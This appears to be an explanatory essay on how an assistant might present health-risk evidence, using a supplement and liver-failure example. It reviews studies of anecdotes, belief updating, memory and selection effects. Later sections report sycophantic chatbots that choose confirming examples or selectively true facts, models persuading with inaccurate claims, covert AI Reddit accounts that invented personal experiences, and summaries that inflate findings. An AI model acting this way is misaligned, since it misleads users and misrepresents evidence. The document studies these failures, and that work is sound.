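Freling, Saini and Yang list charitable giving as one area where anecdotes have too much influence. The usual example is the *identifiable victim effect*, the tendency to give more to one identified person than to a larger group described with statistics. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people five dollars to complete a survey and invited them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave about twice as much as people who read figures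 about millions of hungry people.

The effect now looks much weaker. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined the available experiments in 2016 and found an average correlation of only about 0.05. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman later repeated the 2007 experiment with about 1,000 people and found no effect.

Even a strong effect on giving would not show that people had formed a false belief. A donor may know that millions are hungry and still feel more moved to help Rokia. That may be a poor use of money, but the donor has not misjudged how common hunger is. Similarly, a user who reads about the liver failure and throws the supplement away may not be overestimating the risk. If the supplement only helps a little with sleep, even a very small chance of liver failure could be a good enough reason to stop. An assistant that assumed the user had misjudged the risk could end up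 arguing with someone who had understood the figures.

### When an assistant should expect over-updating

The supplement case has most of the features that lead people to give a story more weight than statistics. The outcome is severe, it concerns the user's own health, and the user may already have taken the supplement and be frightened. An assistant can reasonably expect the user to overestimate the risk, and a bare statistic to correct only part of the error. It should expect this more strongly if the story is a personal testimony, if it contradicts the statistics, or if the user can't see how many people took the supplement without harm. It should expect this less strongly of someone writing a school report on supplements, who has no personal stake in the answer and may well give the figures more weight than the story.

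The assistant's prose style probably matters less than these conditions. Vividness has small effects on average, so rewriting the story in flat language might reduce its influence a little. But it would still be about a person whose liver failed, and Jamie's story was itself told in fairly plain language.

The size of the error is much harder to predict than its direction. The meta-analyses report differences between groups of readers, and a difference of 0.3 standard deviations in attitude can't show by how many percentage points one user overestimates the risk. Some users won't overestimate it at all. An assistant could ask the user how likely they now think an injury is, and would learn more from the answer than from the topic of the question.

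## Too much reaction to weak evidence, too little to strong, and what is remembered

If a user says how likely they think an injury is, an assistant can work out how much the available figures should change that belief, but it can't assume the user will change it by that much. People tend to change their beliefs too much in response to weak evidence and too little in response to strong evidence, and by the next day they have forgotten many of the statistics they read.

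### Knowing the direction but not the distance

Laboratory experiments on belief have mostly found that people react too little to evidence, while studies of financial markets have often found that they react too much. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) argue in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that the strength of the evidence explains much of the difference. People usually know which way news should move their beliefs, such as that a good poll raises a candidate's chances, but few could say by how many percentage points. Someone with no idea how strong evidence is would treat all of it as moderately strong, and so react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence.

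Their model measures the strength of evidence, S, by the size of the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, ignoring the sign. Ratios of 100 and 1/100 are therefore equally strong and point in opposite directions. The person in the model gets the direction right and forms an estimate of the strength that is correct on average but imprecise. Knowing that the estimate is rough, the person then shifts it part of the way towards the strength they expected before looking closely. If strengths and errors follow a convenient bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale, the average result is

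**perceived strength = k × Sᵝ**

where β lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the estimates become less precise. Below some crossing point people perceive evidence as stronger than it is, and above it as weaker.

The model applies only if people notice the evidence, know its direction, have no systematic bias in judging its strength and realise that their estimate is rough. A story of liver failure may well break the third condition, because a user who doesn't consider how the story came to be published will overestimate its strength as evidence from the start.

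### Cards, basketball and markets

In the first experiment, 500 people saw one card from one of two decks and judged which deck it came from. One deck had more spades and the other more diamonds. By changing the mix, the researchers varied the likelihood ratio of a card from about 1.02 to about 20. Participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. The best fit was k = 0.88 and β = 0.76, which puts the switch from over-reaction to under-reaction at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. Earlier single-draw experiments of this kind had not used ratios below 1.5, which helps explain why they found mostly under-reaction. A second experiment, with 500 people and unequal starting probabilities, gave similar results.

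Card problems resemble a mathematics test, so the researchers also recruited 500 basketball fans. They told the fans a team's chance of winning at some point in a game, described the next shot, and asked for the new chance. They compared the answers with those of a calculator built on past games. A basket is weak evidence about the final result in the first quarter and much stronger evidence in the last. The fans gave first-quarter shots about 1.6 times the weight they deserved, and fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of the weight they deserved.

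In real markets nobody knows the correct probability, so Augenblick and colleagues used an indirect test. If p is the probability of an event, p(1 − p) measures the uncertainty about it. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the squared changes in belief should on average add up to the fall in uncertainty. A belief that goes from 50% to 53% and back has moved without reducing any uncertainty, and a market whose prices often move this way is over-reacting.

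They applied the test to bets on about 260,000 sporting events in five sports. Early in games, when news is weak, prices moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and near the end they moved less than it justified. Options on the S&P 500 share index between 1996 and 2018 showed the same pattern, with the switch happening about ten trading days before the options expired.

The card experiments are the best evidence for the theory because they have a known right answer. The market results fit the theory, but other biases can also make prices move too much. The point at which over-reaction turns into under-reaction is also not constant. In Griffin and Tversky's coin experiment, students over-reacted to three heads in three spins, which has a likelihood ratio of about 3.4.

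Suppose the story has left the user in the supplement case thinking there is a 50% chance of H, the higher injury rate of 1 in 1,000. A trial of 3,000 people with no liver injuries has a likelihood ratio of nearly 20 against H, so the user's belief in H should fall to about 5%. If the user reacts like the average participant in the card experiment, it will fall only to about 12%.

The same curve predicts very little over-reaction to the story. If the story's likelihood ratio is 1.1, the user's estimate should rise from 5% to 5.5%, and the curve predicts a rise to 5.8%. So if a story like this frightens someone badly, uncertainty about its strength can't be the whole reason.

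### When there are many possible explanations

Limited attention may be another reason. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) presents a model in which people can't keep every possibility in mind, so they focus on the one most representative of the evidence, meaning the one that makes the evidence most probable compared with the others. They then update imprecisely, which weakens their reaction.

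Their example is an asset that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good asset has a 70% chance of rising in price and a bad one a 30% chance. After a rise, the belief that the asset is good should go from 50% to 70%, but people typically raise it by less. If there are also three middling kinds of asset, with chances of 40%, 50% and 60%, and all five kinds are equally likely, a rise should take the belief in a good asset from 20% to only 28%. But a rise brings the good asset to mind, and people give that possibility too much weight. If they in effect counted the rise twice, they would reach 36%, before allowing for their tendency to adjust too little.

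The researchers tested this with bags of coloured balls. With two possible bags, people generally under-reacted to the colour of a ball. With three, most over-reacted, and that share kept rising up to eleven bags, the most tested. People also over-reacted more when the evidence was noisy or surprising. Imprecise updating alone accounted for nearly all the predictable departures from Bayes' rule with two bags, but for only about 36% of them in the more complex problems. Adding limited attention raised that figure to 92%.

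This complicates the first theory. A ball with a likelihood ratio of 2.3 between the two most extreme bags is above the crossing point in the card experiments, yet people over-reacted to such balls when there were more than two bags. An assistant therefore can't tell from the strength of the evidence alone whether a user will over-react or under-react.

A reader of the liver story has many possibilities to consider. The supplement might be harmless, dangerous only alongside another medicine, contaminated in one batch, or toxic to many people. Liver failure fits the last possibility best and is also surprising, so this account predicts that the reader will over-react. An assistant could draw the user's attention to a milder explanation, but the user might then give that explanation too much weight. Participants did so, and on average under-reacted, when Ba and colleagues drew their attention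 to a possibility chosen more or less at random.

### How neglecting the base rate can make beliefs too moderate

The usual examples of base-rate neglect end in an extreme belief. Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, show that it more often leaves people too unsure. They change Bayes' rule by one exponent:

**new odds = (old odds)^α × likelihood ratio**

With α = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with α = 0 the person ignores the prior. A meta-analysis they cite estimates α at about 0.61 in experiments where people see a single sample and about 0.88 where they revise their beliefs several times. It also found that people gave too little weight to the new evidence as well as to the prior.

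Suppose 5% of the people taking a medical test have a disease, and the test is right 90% of the time whether or not someone has it. After a positive result, the probability of disease is about 32%, but a person who ignores the base rate says 90%, the same error as in the cab problem. However, 86% of the results are negative. After a negative result, the probability of disease is below 1%, but the same person says 10%, so if they began at 5%, they have raised their estimate when they should have lowered it.

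The second kind of error is more common because evidence usually agrees with a well-founded prior. People who neglect base rates change their minds too much, yet on average they end up less certain than they should be.

There is some direct evidence that supporting evidence can weaken a belief. In one of Griffin and Tversky's coin experiments, some students were told there was a 90% probability that the coin favoured heads, and then saw seven heads in ten spins. Their estimates should have risen to 98%, but the median answer was 85%. In a problem of Bar-Hillel's, the base rate of 80% and the sample favoured the same kind of urn. The correct answer was 97%, but the most common one was 75%. These results come from a few conditions in old experiments, so the effect is less certain than base-rate neglect in general.

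If it occurs outside the laboratory, reassurance could backfire. The good health of the user's sister should leave belief in H at almost exactly 5%, but the formula gives about 7% with α = 0.88 and about 14% with α = 0.61. Belief would rise because hearing about the sister made the user reopen the question and give less weight to what they already knew.

Benjamin and colleagues also assume that each time new evidence arrives, the person treats their current belief as the prior and underweights it again. Early evidence therefore counts for less with each update. With α = 0.88, a trial that the assistant mentions first keeps only about 28% of its strength, on the logarithmic scale, after ten further updates. A real conversation is unlikely to work so mechanically, but the model still gives a reason not to follow one strong finding with a string of weak ones, even if they all agree with it.

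### What remains after a day

Even a user who updates their belief by the right amount may not keep that belief. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) measured people's beliefs twice, a day apart. Participants read about three imaginary products and, starting from a prior of 50%, judged how likely it was that a randomly chosen review of each was positive. For one product they received a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another they received a story, which gave the verdict of one randomly selected review and several sentences about the reviewer's experience. In one story, a man called Justin finds stale fish and a rude waiter at a restaurant. For the third product they received no information.

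The final sample had 985 people. The researchers had told participants that the information would affect their pay the next day, and they excluded anyone who admitted writing it down.

| | Statistic | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement from 50%, at once | 20.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Average movement from 50%, a day later | 5.6 points | 12.3 points |
| Share of the effect lost | 73% | 33% |
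| Recalled the type and direction of the information | 27% | 61% |

The statistics had slightly more effect at first and less than half as much a day later. The researchers compared each person's later belief with their earlier one, so the change must come from memory rather than from how persuasive people first found the information.

The immediate effects on people's beliefs were close to what Bayes' rule required, at least if one counts only the verdict in the story. These effects faded, so a day later both groups had moved too little, including the people who had read a story. The harm came from people forgetting the statistics faster than the stories.

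No participant received both a story and a statistic about the same product, as the user in the supplement case does. As a rough illustration, suppose that the two effects add up and fade at the rates above. A story that raises a belief by 18 points and a statistic that lowers it by 21 would leave the belief 3 points below where it started. A day later, the story would still raise it by 12 points and the statistic would lower it by only about 6, so the belief would be about 6 points above where it started, and the assistant's correction would have lasted less than a day.

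### Why stories last longer

Graeber and colleagues explain the difference by interference between similar memories. When someone tries to remember what they read about a product, other memories interfere, and more so the more similar they are to the right one. In the model, the probability of retrieving the right memory is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to every stored memory, including its similarity to itself, which is 1. If two other memories each have a similarity of 0.5 to a statistic, the probability of recalling the statistic is 50%. If they each have a similarity of only 0.1 to a story, because nothing else involved Justin and the stale fish, the probability of recalling the story is about 83%.

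The researchers tested this in several ways:

- They varied the number of products. With one product, stories and statistics faded about equally. With three the gap was wide, and with six wider still, mostly because people remembered the statistics less well.
- They made the other stories resemble the one they were testing. Its effect after a day fell from 4.4 points to 1.3, although its immediate effect had been slightly larger.
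- They asked some people to imagine what a typical review might say. This added no evidence and hardly changed immediate beliefs, but the effect after a day rose from 5.4 points to 7.3.

Emotion seems to matter less, since people correctly recalled 49% of stories with neutral details, compared with 61% of stories whose details matched the verdict and 27% of statistics. Among people who remembered the type and direction of what they had read, statistics lost little of their effect, only slightly more than stories did. Most of the gap therefore came from people who could not recall the statistic at all, rather than from people who remembered it vaguely.

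The experiment used unfamiliar products in an online survey and spanned only a day. It doesn't show whether a user worried about their own liver would keep repeating a reassuring figure to themselves or think about the patient all evening.

### Stories that turn out to be false

Sometimes an assistant discovers that a story has no bearing on the question. The patient might have taken a different supplement with a similar name, for example. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) studied this kind of error in *Learning From False Stories*. They showed 1,500 people an analyst's verdict on each of four imaginary companies, either alone or with a paragraph of reasons. Participants knew that each verdict had an even chance of being about some other company. They estimated the share of analysts who rated the company positively, learned whether the verdict was relevant, and then estimated the share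 again.

If the verdict was about another company, the second estimate should have returned to 50%. Instead, it stayed off in the direction of the verdict, by 1.3 percentage points after a bare verdict and 4.2 points after a verdict with a story. The researchers call the bare verdict a statistic or quantitative information, but it is one analyst's opinion, so the experiment does not show how people respond when a large body of data is retracted.

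The effect survived when participants had to confirm that they had read the correction, which suggests that it wasn't just due to people missing it. It also survived when the researchers said the verdict was irrelevant before showing it. In that version, the story still moved people by 3.5 points and the bare verdict by 0.5. So a story may still influence users even if an assistant introduces it with "this was about a different product".

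Musolff and colleagues suggest that a story makes people imagine the company, which shifts their background impression of it. People can subtract the verdict when they learn that it was irrelevant, but not the changed impression. In a further experiment, people reported more vivid images after irrelevant stories than after irrelevant verdicts. When they described the company aloud, their tone of voice also followed the direction of the story more closely than that of the verdict.

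Neutral stories, with facts such as the company's industry and offices, left no statistically significant extra effect. The researchers conclude that the lasting effect comes from the evaluative content. This is plausible but not settled, because the 95% interval for the neutral stories' extra effect runs from −0.7 to 2.4 points, which reaches the 2.4-point extra effect of the original stories in text form.

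A shift of four points is small, but these were short, generic paragraphs about unfamiliar companies. A detailed account of a real illness might have a larger effect. Participants were also slightly more confident in their estimates after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant verdict, although the estimates were less accurate.

### What an assistant should do about both errors

Telling users to discount anecdotes doesn't correct their underreaction to strong evidence. The user who should have gone from 50% to 5% after the trial of 3,000 people, but stopped at 12%, needs to give the trial more weight. People usually know which way evidence should move their estimate but not how far, so the assistant should tell them how far. It could say that if the supplement injured 1 user in 1,000, a trial of this size would have found at least one injury about 95% of the time. If it says only that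 "a large trial found no injuries", the user has to guess how strong that evidence is.

Discounting a single case can also be a mistake when the case is strong evidence. The injured user drawn at random, who should raise belief in H from 5% to 84%, is stronger evidence than any card in the experiments. If the fitted curve holds for evidence this strong, people would raise their belief to only about 47%. A warning about anecdotes would then push them further from the right answer.

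An assistant also cannot rely on users to ask for the evidence they need. Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy cards before judging, and participants bought too many weak cards and too few strong ones, given what the information was worth. A frightened user may similarly ask for more stories of liver failure when one good trial would be more useful.

Users will remember a statistic the next day only if it is easy to retrieve. The interference experiments suggest that an assistant should give one important figure rather than six similar ones, and attach it to something distinctive, such as where and how the researchers followed the 3,000 people. The details should be true and fairly neutral, since users may remember the impression left by evaluative ones after they have forgotten the evidence. Even then, the statistic will probably fade more than a story would. Imagining a review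 helped people remember, but the effect after a day was still well below that of the stories in the main experiment. Developers will miss this loss if they only ask users what they believe straight after reading an answer. If the user returns to the subject later, the assistant should give the figure again and not assume that the user remembers it.

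## How an example was chosen decides what it shows

When a user asks for another story of liver failure, an assistant with a search tool will usually find one. How much the new story adds as evidence depends on its *selection process*, the way it came to be reported or retrieved. A patient's story should change beliefs a lot if the patient was picked at random, but hardly at all if the same patient was found by searching for the most striking case.

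One injured user, drawn at random, raised belief in H (a rate of 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100,000) from 5% to 84%. Suppose instead that a million people take the supplement and somebody searches all of them for an injury. If H is true, about 1,000 of them are injured. If H is false, about 10 are, and the chance of at least one injury is still 99.995%. A search that can find any of these injuries will almost certainly succeed either way, so its success has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and belief in H should stay at about 5%.

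Between these extremes, the result depends on how many users the search covers:

| Users searched | Chance of finding an injury if H is true | Chance if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief in H, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 100 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1% | 64 | 77% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% | 10.5 | 36% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | 1.0 | 5% |

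In practice, few injuries become stories. If writers describe only 1 injury in 100, a million users produce about 10 stories if H is true and 0.1 if it is false, so finding at least one story again has a likelihood ratio of about 10.5. Other causes of liver injury lower the ratio. If they injure 1 user in 10,000 and writers blame the supplement for those cases too, the expected numbers of stories are 11 and 1.1. The ratio is then about 1.5, and belief should rise only to about 7%. A ratio near 1 is therefore a fair guess for a popular product, but an assistant shouldn't assume it for every story.

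It also matters when the search stopped. Someone who stops at the first story learns only that there is at least one, while someone who searches thoroughly and finds no second story learns that there is probably only one. Leaving other causes aside, if we expect 10 stories when H is true and 0.1 when it is false, exactly one story is about 200 times as probable if H is false. Belief in H should then fall from 5% to about 0.03%. An assistant that reports only "I found a case" leaves out how thoroughly it searched, which determines whether the user should be more worried or less.

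### True statements from someone with a purpose

Scott Alexander's blog post *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) begins with a long list of crimes by cardiologists. Several performed hundreds of unnecessary operations for money, others harassed colleagues, and one hired a hitman to kill a rival. Alexander then admits that he picked cardiologists more or less at random and knows of no evidence that they behave worse than other people.

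Scott Alexander's post "Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers" discusses an example by Alyssa Vance. There are over a billion Chinese people, so if one in a thousand is a robber, a hostile speaker has a million true examples to offer. Reciting one every ten seconds for twelve hours a day would take nearly eight months (the post says four), and the audience would still not know whether Chinese people rob more often than anyone else. More cases don't solve the problem if the speaker selects them all in the same way, so the usual advice not to generalise from one case is not enough.

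The audience doesn't know the denominator. Alexander asks readers who have heard many stories of police brutality whether they know, even roughly, how many police officers the United States has. Someone who had assumed 100,000 and learns that there are a million should divide their estimate of the rate by ten. Most people have never looked up the number, and the stories don't include it. The post cites a 2015 poll in which 58% of likely American voters said there was a "war on police". That year was on course to be one of the safest for officers since 1887, judging by how many were shot dead.

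Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, states the general principle. The evidence is not only the fact that a speaker reports but also that this speaker, following some rule for what to report, chose to report it. In his example, a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with equal prior probability. Somebody flips it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky's answer is that the probability of a heads-biased coin could then be almost anything. Three possible rules show how far it can vary:

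- The speaker decided before the flips to report those three. The likelihood ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and the probability is 89%.
- The speaker wanted to name three heads and picked them from however many there were. Either coin will usually produce at least three, so the ratio is only about 1.4 and the probability 59%.
- The speaker reports every head. The other seven flips were therefore tails, the ratio is 1/16, and the probability is 6%.

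Yudkowsky also warns against using this as an excuse to ignore unwelcome arguments. Facts that an opponent selected are still facts, and people who know a subject well have little reason to suspect hidden evidence on the other side. The warning applies to assistants too. When a story was cherry-picked, they should work out how the selection changed the likelihood ratio, which may still be well above 1.

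In the discussion under *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky adds that belief should rise while a one-sided arguer keeps producing good points and drop sharply when the arguer runs out. The same reasoning applies when a thorough search finds only one story, because there should have been more if the hypothesis were true.

### Searches that start from the user's belief

Before search engines, collecting ten cases of liver failure from one supplement took some work, and the difficulty gave the collector a rough idea of how rare such cases were. An assistant can collect them in seconds, and the user sees only the result. It can probably find a similar set for almost any widely used product.

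This can happen without anyone intending it. A frightened user asks about "liver failure" from the supplement, the assistant searches for those words, and every result describes a liver failure. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) examined this process in 21 studies with Google, ChatGPT, an AI-powered version of Bing and tools of their own. People's existing beliefs shaped their search terms. Someone who suspects that caffeine is harmful, for instance, may search for "caffeine health risks" rather than "caffeine health effects". Because the results kept closely to the search terms, searching did less to change people's beliefs.

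Users seem unlikely to correct for this themselves. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke found that a substantial fraction of participants considered only the information in front of them and used the average of a selected sample as their estimate for the whole population. In *Everyday Econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024) found strong evidence of the same neglect in an investment game where people could learn from others' outcomes.

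Leung and Urminsky also found that prompting users to allow for their narrow searches did little. Making the search engine or chatbot return broader results worked better, and according to Scientific American, participants rated those results as just as useful and relevant. An assistant could broaden its results too, since it controls its own search terms. But the studies measured whether people changed their beliefs more, and a larger change isn't always more accurate. A broad search on the supplement might return five reports of liver failure and five enthusiastic reviews, and the assistant still couldn't tell from them how common liver failure is among people who take it.

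### Examples that fit the user's guess

An assistant can also choose examples because they agree with what the user has just said. Common training methods encourage *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) proved a result about how such examples affect a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly but believes the examples come from the world at large.

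In their model, the user holds several hypotheses with various probabilities and states one of them, choosing each as often as its probability. The chatbot then invents or selects an example of the kind that would be typical if the stated hypothesis were true. The user updates on it. Averaged over the hypotheses the user might state and the examples the chatbot might give, the calculation is:

**average new belief in h = Σ over examples d of [p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)] × p(d) = p(h)**

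The p(d) inside the square brackets is how probable the user thinks the example is across all the hypotheses. The p(d) outside them is how often the chatbot gives that example. The chatbot takes its hypothesis from the user, so each example turns up exactly as often as the user expected. The two terms are therefore equal and cancel, and on average the user's belief in each hypothesis does not change.

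Suppose a user thinks explanation A is 70% likely and explanation B 30%, and a certain kind of example has an 80% chance of appearing if A is true and a 20% chance if B is true. If the chatbot chooses examples according to the user's beliefs, it will produce that kind 62% of the time. The user's belief in A will rise to 90% when it does and fall to 37% when it doesn't, so the average stays at 70%. This holds whether A or B is true, because the chatbot's choice doesn't depend on which one is true. If B were true and the examples came from the world, the user's belief in A would fall to about 48% on average after one example.

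As the exchanges continue, however, each user moves away from 70% and becomes nearly certain of one explanation. About 70% of these users end up nearly certain of A and 30% of B, whichever is true, so they gain confidence without getting any closer to the truth.

The assumption that people state each hypothesis in proportion to how strongly they believe it simplifies the proof but is not very realistic. If the user always named the favourite, A, the average belief in A would rise to about 80% after one example, even if A were false. The problem therefore remains when people behave more naturally, and may be worse than the proof suggests.

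### The number-rule experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea by giving 557 people a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "even numbers increasing by two". They stated a guess, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The game ended after three rounds.

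All the sequences were meant to obey the true rule. One version of the chatbot had instructions to give sequences that also fitted the participant's guess, such as 8, 10, 12. Another had instructions to give sequences that broke the guess, such as 2, 8, 14. A third took its sequences from a prepared random list, regardless of the participant's guess. The default version had no instructions about choosing sequences.

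| Chatbot's sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Chosen to break the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

With a fifth version, which praised participants enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule. People who used the default chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as those who saw random sequences, and they became slightly more confident although nearly all of them were wrong. Confidence fell sharply among people who saw random sequences, which was mostly appropriate because about 70% of them had not found the rule either.

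The evidence for an effect on confidence is stronger than the evidence for an effect on discovery. Sequences that fitted the guess raised confidence and sequences that contradicted it lowered confidence, and the difference was large. But the difference in discovery between those two groups, 8.4% against 14.1%, was not statistically significant. The comparison between the default chatbot and random sequences was exploratory, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

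People also dropped out unevenly. About 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with about 2% of the group whose sequences fitted their guesses. The default chatbot's users did about as badly as users of the chatbot instructed to choose confirming examples, and Batista and Griffiths infer from this that the default chatbot was choosing them too. Other habits of the default chatbot might have the same effect.

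Random examples also work unusually well in the puzzle, where a single sequence like 40, 6, 14 refutes "increasing by two". In the supplement case, a few random stories would almost certainly all be about healthy people, so they would settle nothing, but a rate based on many users could settle the question.

### Why a rule against false statements is not enough

The default chatbot kept people from finding the rule without having to lie. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of selective truth-telling in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. In each of 100 rounds, a simulated user voices an opinion, and the chatbot looks at two facts and reports one. Each fact points towards the truth 60% of the time. An impartial chatbot picks one of the two at random, so it reports a misleading fact 40% of the time. A sycophantic but truthful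 chatbot picks whichever fact best supports the user's opinion. If that opinion is false, the chatbot can support it whenever at least one of the two facts is misleading, which happens 64% of the time. A user who assumes the facts were picked at random will then move, on average, further from the truth.

The simulation counted how often users became 99% sure of the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half of the conversations with one that always agreed and was free to invent facts. Limiting the chatbot to true facts made this outcome rarer but did not eliminate it. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in only a tenth of its replies misled users significantly more often than an impartial one.

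Chandra and colleagues then simulated users who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how sycophantic it was. These users were misled less often, but a chatbot that selected true facts misled them more than one that made facts up, probably because selection is harder to detect. Real users are not ideal Bayesians and may stop listening to a sycophantic chatbot earlier or later than the model predicts. But the simulation shows that even perfect reasoning and a warning would not fully protect them.

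### Many facts on one side

An assistant can also persuade without stories. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with models trying to persuade them. Instructions to supply facts and evidence worked better than any of the other seven strategies, which included storytelling. They moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, against 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Differences in the number of checkable claims explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own training. But instructions to supply facts also tended to make the models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% otherwise.

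A later set of experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of volume. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with elite debaters who had practised against them. With no limit on how much they could write, the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and were 4.1 points more persuasive than the debaters. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and message length, the models made about 12 claims and the advantage disappeared. Shorter messages differ in other ways, but the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Among the people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

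These experiments mostly concern policies, where there is no correct opinion to compare people with. Responding to more facts can also be reasonable. Ten independent facts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of about 58. But multiplying the ratios is valid only if the speaker would have reported contrary facts as readily. On a question with hundreds of facts on each side, a persuader could find ten for either conclusion, and the ten that the reader sees are then little stronger as evidence than one liver story chosen from a million users.

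*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studies persuasion about conspiracy theories, a subject where the right answer is usually clear. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. In the second experiment, standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. The third experiment added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6.

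Part of that improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory at all. When it did, it kept 64% of its earlier effect. About 6% of the claims it made for the theories were still false, but belief also rose by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model was misleading people with true statements, by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. In all the experiments, a follow-up conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. Such a follow-up has little to correct if every claim is true and the problem is which facts the model chose.

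### Anecdotes in a covert field experiment

When models can choose their own tactics, they may use vivid cases as well as facts. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The experiment caused an outcry when it became public, and Reddit banned the accounts. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments the accounts had posted.

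One study of AI-written comments found that 43.8% used vivid or emotional cases as implicit evidence of how common something was, 20.4% drew a general conclusion from a few cases, and 64.7% claimed authority from personal experience. A model has no jobs, illnesses or relatives, so it must have invented these experiences. An invented case is the extreme of selection, because a model can write one equally well whether the claim it illustrates is true or false. The case therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence for the claim, however convincing its details are.

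Only 1.4% of the comments counted as neglecting a base rate, but this is weak evidence that the error is rare. The coding rules allowed that label only when the context supplied a base rate, and anecdotal arguments seldom include one.

The figures do not describe how assistants normally behave. The models were trying to persuade, reportedly had instructions not to put ethics first, and wrote sixteen drafts of each comment, from which another model chose one. A language model also did the coding, and two people who checked 400 of its labels mostly agreed with them. But the same sample had helped to refine the coding rules, so the agreement probably somewhat overstates how accurate the labels are. The analysis does not measure whether the anecdotes changed anyone's mind.

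An assistant that isn't trying to persuade anyone can still pass on examples that someone else selected. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found that models often accept conclusions that a selection of true fragments does not establish. If an assistant reads ten search results about liver failure and concludes that the supplement is dangerous, it has made the same mistake as a user who judges the risk from selected cases. To avoid this, the assistant needs to track what it searched for, when it stopped looking and how many people take the supplement, and report these along with the story.

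## What happens to caveats when models summarise research

Once an assistant has found a relevant study, it has to describe it in a sentence or two, and the words that limit a finding are often the easiest to cut. Suppose the report of a small sleep trial concludes: "In a trial of 40 adults with insomnia, the supplement may have improved sleep." This can become a much broader claim in three steps:

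1. The sample disappears: "The supplement may have improved sleep."
2. The past tense becomes present: "The supplement may improve sleep."
3. "May" becomes "is": "The supplement is an effective sleep aid."

Each step removes a caveat, though it looks like ordinary editing. Dropping the sample hides how few people the researchers studied and who they were. Changing the tense turns a report about those people into a claim about anyone who takes the supplement. Dropping "may" raises the text's *expressed certainty*, which is how sure it sounds regardless of the evidence.

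### Broader conclusions in summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, were the first to measure such changes on a large scale. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, mostly of 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it was in the present tense, recommended an action, or was a *generic*, a statement about a whole category without a word like "some" or "most".

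One abstract concluded that the diabetes drug dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, although the conclusion did not mention safety.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts had many more:

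| Model | Broad conclusions after a plain request | After a request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

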